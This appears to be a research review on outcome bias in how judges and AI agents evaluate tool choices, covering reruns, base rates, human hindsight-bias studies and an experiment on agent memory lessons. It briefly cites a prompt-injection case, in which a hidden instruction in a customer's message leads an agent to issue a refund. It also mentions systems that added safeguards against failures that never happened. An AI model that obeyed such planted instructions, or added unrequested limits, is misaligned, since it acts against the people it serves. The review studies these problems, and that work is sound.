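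When results depend on chance, a judge can mistake luck for an action's usual effect. Averaging over many runs in training removes some of this error. If tool A works 90% of the time and tool B 60%, a judge who scores each use 1 when it works and 0 when it fails will give them average scores of about 0.9 and 0.6. But helpfulness is not the same as the chance of final success. Suppose a safe step always makes a little progress and leads to success 30% of the time, while a risky step makes great progress half the time and leads to success 45% of the time. A judge could reasonably score the safe step 0.6 every time, and the risky step 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. The safe step would then have the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.5, although it leads to success less often. In a post-mortem of one run, the judge has no average to use, and a sensible risky step that failed gets 0.

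Liu and colleagues tested the approach in only two text environments, with at most 30 actions per run, and they leave open whether it works in longer tasks such as software engineering.

### Judging by the final reply

Some judges see even less than one full record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model that read only a customer's request and the support agent's final reply, not the true result, such as how much the agent had refunded. The test contained 100 correct runs and 300 runs with a single planted mistake each. In 200 of those 300, the mistake left the reply unchanged. For example, an agent might pay a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, and get the right result by luck if the customer was.

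The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with each type of mistake that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because the text it read was identical, so these flags don't show that it detected the mistakes. Its verdicts mostly depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in which the order was non-refundable, too old or another customer's. Overall, it flagged 33% of correct runs. If only 5% of an agent's runs contained a mistake, about 9% of this judge's flags would be right.

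When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all 200 of these mistakes and flagged none of the correct runs. It could find each mistake from a single record, without data on how often the alternatives succeed, because the company's written procedure required the eligibility check whatever the result. No such rule exists for most choices between two reasonable tools.

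The judge's instructions also mattered. It flagged these mistakes 100 percentage points more often than correct runs when it was told to check each step, but 69 points more often when it saw every step and was told to judge only the reply. Even when it checked each step, the judge often missed false promises in the reply. Of the four that Mohammadi planted, it caught one all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 runs.

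Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones. When the 14-billion-parameter model worked as the support agent, automatic checks found problems in 13 of its 60 runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those.

### Rerunning from the same state

The most direct way to learn what would have happened after another action is to try it. A tester restores the environment to the state just before the step, then runs the agent from there several times with the original action and several times with a replacement. Zhang proves that the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the effect of switching actions. Both sets of reruns must start from the same complete state and use the same later policy, time limit, scoring and sources of randomness. If the replacements are sampled from the agent's own policy, the original action's return minus theirs is, on average,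 the original action's advantage.

Testing whether a replacement action is better requires new reruns of both the replacement and the original action. Suppose tool A failed by chance in one run but would succeed in 90% of reruns, while tool B would succeed in 60%. Switching to B lowers the success rate by 30 points, but to a tester who reruns only B, the switch would seem to repair most failures. Comparing B's reruns with the original run repeats the selection error, since the tester is looking at that run only because it failed.

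*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a benchmark. Models read 62 failed runs from a simulated retail back office and could replace one action in each. The original agent then continued five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences among the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When a program replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded, so without the control, changing nothing would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

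Acting on a plausible diagnosis can also make the result worse. In one run, most models rewrote an email near the end, which typically raised the success rate from 1 in 5 to 5 in 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount, and the success rate fell from 3 in 5 to 0 in 5.

A single verdict based on five reruns is unreliable. The true difference between the two tools is 0.3, but with five reruns of each, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.26. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 33 reruns of each tool.

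The failures in *ReplayRCA* are also not typical. Canale and Soulis collected 124 ordinary failures and kept only the half that the agent tended to repeat. A chance failure of tool A would almost never qualify, because A usually succeeds on a second try. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can repair a persistent mistake, but not whether they can recognise a failed run that contains no mistake.

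Failed runs with no single decisive mistake may be common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that reruns could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where the share is low, annotators almost always labelled the step where the agent gave up as decisive, so a program that always names the last step does very well. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step reduced its improvement from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

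Accuracy against labels is hard to interpret because some misses may be reasonable answers to a question with no single right answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14% for naming the labelled step on the Who&When benchmark. In *CatchBench* (2026), current models still miss the labelled step in about half of failed runs. In one example from *Causal Agent Replay*, a hidden instruction in a customer's message tells an agent to issue a refund. The agent makes the decision one step before it issues the refund command, which is the obvious step to blame.

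Restoring a state is harder than copying its files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then compared the restored copies with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored states continued differently from the original run, and at 20%, 20 did. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator, and all 24 matched the original run once it was saved too.

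A rerun needs to reproduce the original chance events exactly only if we want to know whether B would have succeeded in this particular run. To learn how well a tool usually works, we can draw new chance events with the right probabilities. We can't answer either question with reruns if the agent acted on a live website that has since changed, or if nobody saved the relevant state.

### Giving the judge base rates

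If reruns are impossible, an operator can tell the judge how often the agent uses each tool and how often each tool fails. If these figures are exact and apply to the same kind of state, the judge can use them to calculate the hindsight ratio, and the correction is again unbiased. The judge then needs the transcript only to see what happened in that run.

Figures from ordinary logs can mislead because agents don't choose their tools at random. Suppose tool B is slightly better than tool A on both easy tasks (96% success versus 92%) and hard ones (50% versus 40%). If 78% of B's runs but only 4% of A's are on hard tasks, the log will show success rates of about 60% for B and 90% for A. For a comparison from logs, Zhang requires that the agent sometimes takes each action in a given state, and that nothing other than the state affects both the choice of action and the result. If the log does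 not record difficulty, no calculation can remove the error in this comparison.

A judge may also fail to use the figures it receives. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the sessions that chose the worse tool after reading a lesson from a failure had also been given both tools' success rates.

### Hiding the outcome or changing the question

If the judge reads the trajectory only up to and including the action, later luck cannot affect the score, so choosing tool A scores the same whether it later succeeds or fails. But the score is unbiased only if the judge's expectations are correct on average. In a task that called for a heated mug in a cabinet, JEV, shown the trajectory only up to each action, scored putting a cold mug there at 0.79 and going to the microwave at 0.23. Adding only the environment's next response raised the score for putting the cold mug away to 0.90. JEV gave more credit to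 the steps toward heating the mug only when it was shown more of the run.

A judge can sometimes diagnose a failure well without knowing the result. Canale and Soulis had four models watch the same 62 failing runs live, without being told how they would end. Each model could replace one action before an irreversible step. Three did about as well as when they read the finished run and knew that it had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse, improving by 30.6 points instead of 45.2, partly because it often intervened too early. This is limited evidence about hiding outcomes, since the live models also had fewer steps to choose from. Experiments that give judges the same decision with different outcomes measure the effect of the outcome more directly.

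Asking the judge whether an action was helpful reduces a different error, which is giving every step the score of the whole run. The question gives the judge no information about how often the action works, so it cannot make the score unbiased when chance affects the outcome.

A judge's predictions of success can serve as a baseline without biasing training, even if they are inaccurate, as long as the judge makes them from the state before the agent acts. JEV's scores cannot serve as this baseline because JEV's input includes the action it scores.

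Reruns can also correct a judge's average score. An operator could use a judge that takes little compute to score every use of tool B, then rerun a random sample of those decisions. If the judge's scores average 0.7 overall, and the success rate in the reruns is 0.1 below the judge's average score for the sampled decisions, the corrected estimate for B is 0.6. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, as long as the sample is random and the reruns are sound. The correction applies only to B's average, so the judge's score for any one run can still be wrong.

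## Experiments that change only the outcome

An experimenter can measure how much a result sways judges by describing the same decision twice and changing only how it turned out. If the judges know everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, they learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. Their average verdict should therefore be the same after a success as after a failure, and any difference is an effect of the result.

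Baron and Hershey stated the odds and limited what else the decision maker could have known, so that any difference in how participants rated the same decision after good and bad outcomes would reflect outcome bias and not a changed view of the risk.

### How predictable a result seems

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) studied how knowing an outcome changes people's probability estimates. People read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The campaign could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some people read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that said which of the four outcomes had supposedly occurred. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

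People gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, even if it was unlikely or the report was false. They were largely unaware of this effect. In a second experiment, people who knew the outcome overestimated how likely they would have thought it without that knowledge. In a third, they overestimated how likely it had seemed to people who did not know the outcome.

Hedden's defence of hindsight applies best to the first experiment, because someone who is unsure how to interpret the passage can learn from the outcome. It is harder to apply to the third, where the correct answer is what other people said.

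Replications have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo failed to reproduce Fischhoff's result and concluded that the experiment has low replicability. A 2024 replication by Pinto also found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome.

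### How good a decision seems

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. In different versions, either the man or his physician chose the operation, and it either succeeded or killed him.

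Across all the matched cases, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. Before rating the decision, everyone had to answer correctly what percentage of patients die from the operation. The table shows the average ratings:

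| Who decided | Original: success | Original: death | Replication: success | Replication: death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect in the replication was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. Neither study included a version without a result, so we can't tell how much a success raised the ratings and how much a death lowered them.

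Participants in the two studies differed on whether results should count when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said results should not count. These seven still gave higher ratings after successes. In the replication, most people thought results should count, but the 44 who said they should not also rated the decision higher after a success, by 0.75 points. So part of the effect may reflect a considered view about how to judge decisions, but it also appears in people who reject that view.

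A medical case leaves some doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. The result gave no information about the odds or about what the man knew.

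Baron and Hershey tested the explanation that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to support, such as the risk of death after a patient has died. They found some evidence for this, but not in every group of cases, and concluded that it could not explain the whole effect.

### Legal and clinical judgments by language models

A language model can judge both versions of a case in separate sessions, without remembering its earlier answer. Almeida and colleagues (2024) used language models to repeat a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. Nakayashiki reports that the effects were much larger in the models than in people. Almeida and colleagues first released this work in 2023, so it may not describe current models.

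Nakayashiki also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which language models' judgments shifted with hindsight when the models saw complete clinical timelines. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports a similar comparison. For each point in a hospital case, a model received all the objective evidence from the case, including later evidence, and had to make the decision for that point. Some models relied on evidence that did not exist yet. The audit counted only explicit reliance on later evidence, so models may have relied on it more often than the audit found.

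Showing a complete timeline changes more than the outcome. A laboratory result that identifies an infection on the third day is good evidence about what the patient had on the first day. A model that uses it may give a more accurate diagnosis but a worse answer about what a doctor should have done at the time. These comparisons therefore measure how well a model ignores all later information, not only luck. Hindsight can also enter the case description. For example, a summary written after the diagnosis may emphasize the symptoms that turned out to matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) investigates this problem.

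### Turning one result into a lesson

Nakayashiki's October 2026 experiment on written lessons is closer to the two-tool example. Many agents now save such lessons from their runs and read them before new tasks.

The experiment used 256 invented situations, which Nakayashiki calls worlds. Each had a routine task, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and two tools that could do it. A log listed the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, with a gap of at least 15 percentage points. The two tools cost the same.

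For each world, Nakayashiki wrote four versions of a previous run. The agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the tool either worked or failed with a temporary error, such as a server that was briefly unavailable. For each choice, the two versions differed only in the result.

A model then read one run and wrote a lesson from it. Its instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successful and failed runs. After a failure, the model must reflect on why the run failed and propose ways to prevent another failure.

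Next, a fresh session of the same model, called the reader, chose a tool for a new run. It received the full log, the previous result and one item from memory: the lesson from the previous run, the lesson from the version of that run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a plain order to use the worse tool. Other readers received lessons that the model had written under two revised sets of instructions.

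Nakayashiki fixed and published the plan before the main run. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one:

| Item in memory | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
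| Order to use the worse tool | 15.0% | 17.6% |

The main measure is how much more the rate differed between success and failure with the matching lesson than with the irrelevant fact. With the lesson, the rate rose from 0.1% after a success to 11.6% after a failure. With the irrelevant fact, it rose from 0.1% to 0.4%. The lessons therefore added 11.2 percentage points to the increase, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

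Readers who saw the irrelevant fact also knew that the better tool had just failed, yet almost none of them switched. Readers who saw the failure lesson after a success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. In this experiment, the effect required both a failed result and the failure lesson.

The advice in the lesson may have changed the choice, or reading about the failure a second time may have made it seem more important. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give readers a memory item that records the failure without any advice. Nakayashiki did not include this control.

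### The correct update after one failure

Suppose the better tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, or 85.0%, and the worse one in 145 of 240, or 60.4%. If the better tool fails once more, its record drops to 204 of 241, or 84.6%, which is still about 24 points ahead. A reader would have to count that failure 98 times before the better tool fell behind.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, switching after a failure would be correct whenever the better tool's chance of success on the next run is below 60.4%.

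A sentence in the log ruled this out in half of the worlds. According to the log, there had been no outages, and failures were independent, one-off events. The lessons raised the rate of worse choices by 4.2 points in those worlds and by 18.1 points in the other half, so the 4.2-point increase is the better measure of clear error.

Even in the worlds without the sentence, the lesson gave the reader no new evidence, because the writer had seen only the log and the result of one run, and the reader had both. If the failure was a good reason to suspect a fault, the readers with the irrelevant fact had the same reason, yet they almost never switched. But the readers did not know that the lesson was based on a single run. Their instructions described memory items only as saved from earlier runs, so they could have assumed that the lesson reflected wider experience.

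Given the record above and independent failures, a reader that always kept the better tool would succeed 85% of the time. If it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, the average rate, its success would fall to about 82%. At the rate for Qwen 3.8 Max, the model with the largest effect, success would fall to about 75%.

### Lucky successes of the worse tool

A lesson could also lead readers to choose the worse tool if that tool happened to work and the writer recommended it. This hardly ever happened. After a lucky success, readers chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The effect was 0.2 points by the main measure, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

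This shows that any average effect on the next choice was small, but it doesn't show that lucky successes are harmless. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

Several features of the experiment could explain why failures mattered more. After a lucky success, the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. The instructions for failed runs also assume that something needs fixing, but those for successful runs do not. Nakayashiki cites related work by Wang and colleagues in which systems that revise an agent's set-up added safeguards against failures that had never happened. One of the conditions under which they did this was that their instructions assumed there had been failures. Finally, the agent in the scripted runs gave a reason when it chose the better tool but none when it chose the worse one, so the two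 kinds of run differed in more than the quality of the choice.

### Differences between models and instructions

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a three-sentence note telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat one result as proof that the decision was right or wrong, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single version, which also told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change.

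The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Original instructions | With the added note | Single version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
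| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Three models never chose the worse tool, so learning from written lessons does not inevitably cause the effect. But each model read only its own lessons. A model that rarely chose the worse tool might write better lessons, read them more critically, or both. Having models read one another's lessons would separate these abilities.

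The examples Nakayashiki prints suggest that writing matters. In one world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other backup tool in the same run whenever the first one fails, which can be good advice when a run allows another attempt. But the reader applied it to the start of the next run and began with the worse tool, even though its log included the sentence about independent failures.

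In such a case, the writer may not have concluded that the original choice was poor. The reader may have applied sensible advice in the wrong situation. In one lesson, Grok 4.7 described the historical success rate as "a weak tie-break, not a health check", which is a clearer case of a bad conclusion. The experiment shows that chance results affected later choices. It does not show how much of this effect came from outcome bias in judging the earlier decision, because Nakayashiki did not count how often each kind of lesson occurred.

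A lesson could have this effect without mentioning the worse tool. None of the lessons that Grok 4.7 wrote from chance failures named it, while 67% of those from Claude Opus 5.5 did. Kimi K3 never obeyed a plain order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed one in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but both switched to that tool after reading their own lessons.

Both revised sets of instructions reduced the average rate. The single version had the lower average, but it changed two things at once, and Nakayashiki had not planned a test comparing the two revisions. The added note reliably reduced the rate for three of the six most affected models, and the single version did so for five. Neither made a clear difference with Mistral Large 4.

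These tests also favour caution because every failure was temporary, so a writer that always recommended no change would have scored perfectly. That writer would have missed a tool that had really broken, and a writer that followed the added note too strictly might have missed it too. A fair test of either revision would mix chance failures with failures that do signal a change, then count both the unnecessary changes recommended and the necessary ones missed.

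The tasks were also synthetic, and a reader had to name one of two tools. It could not first check, as a real agent might, whether the server was working again. Nakayashiki collected one answer for each combination of model, world, memory item and previous result, all on the same day. The readers also had an accurate log, which many agents lack. Without it, a lesson might have had more influence.

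### Why later runs may not correct a lesson

A policy update based on a single chance failure of tool A also points the wrong way, but the updates from A's more frequent successes outweigh it.

The lessons in Nakayashiki's experiment did not balance in this way. Readers given an irrelevant fact already chose the better tool more than 99% of the time, so a lesson from a success could hardly help, while a lesson from a failure could do much more harm. Suppose the better tool fails in 15% of its runs, and the agent reads the lesson from each run once, before the next run. With the average rates above, the lessons would raise the rate at which the agent chooses the worse tool by 0.15 × 11.2, or about 1.7 percentage points, over all those runs. More runs would not reduce this figure, so it is a bias and not just noise.

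Policy updates and stored lessons also differ in step size. A policy update normally changes an action's probability only slightly, and the designer can make the steps smaller. A stored lesson enters the prompt in full each time the agent retrieves it, and it can keep influencing choices long after the run that produced it. If the lesson leads the agent to stop using the better tool, the agent also stops collecting the successes that would show the lesson is wrong.

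Later lessons might correct an earlier one, and a designer could have the agent merge or delete lessons as evidence accumulates. Nakayashiki tested only one lesson, read once, so the experiment cannot show whether such errors grow or cancel out. Two earlier studies that Nakayashiki cites give some reason to worry that they grow. Xiong and colleagues found that agents follow retrieved experiences closely, so that errors in memory spread. Ye and colleagues found that the gains from two memory-based methods varied widely between repeated runs and depended on the order of the tasks. Early luck could produce that pattern, but so could other causes.

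Nobody trained a model on the lessons or choices in Nakayashiki's experiment, so it does not show how such verdicts would work as training rewards.

An agent could instead store its results as counts, which it would keep correcting as later successes came in. But Nakayashiki's readers saw such counts and still sometimes gave more weight to the lesson.
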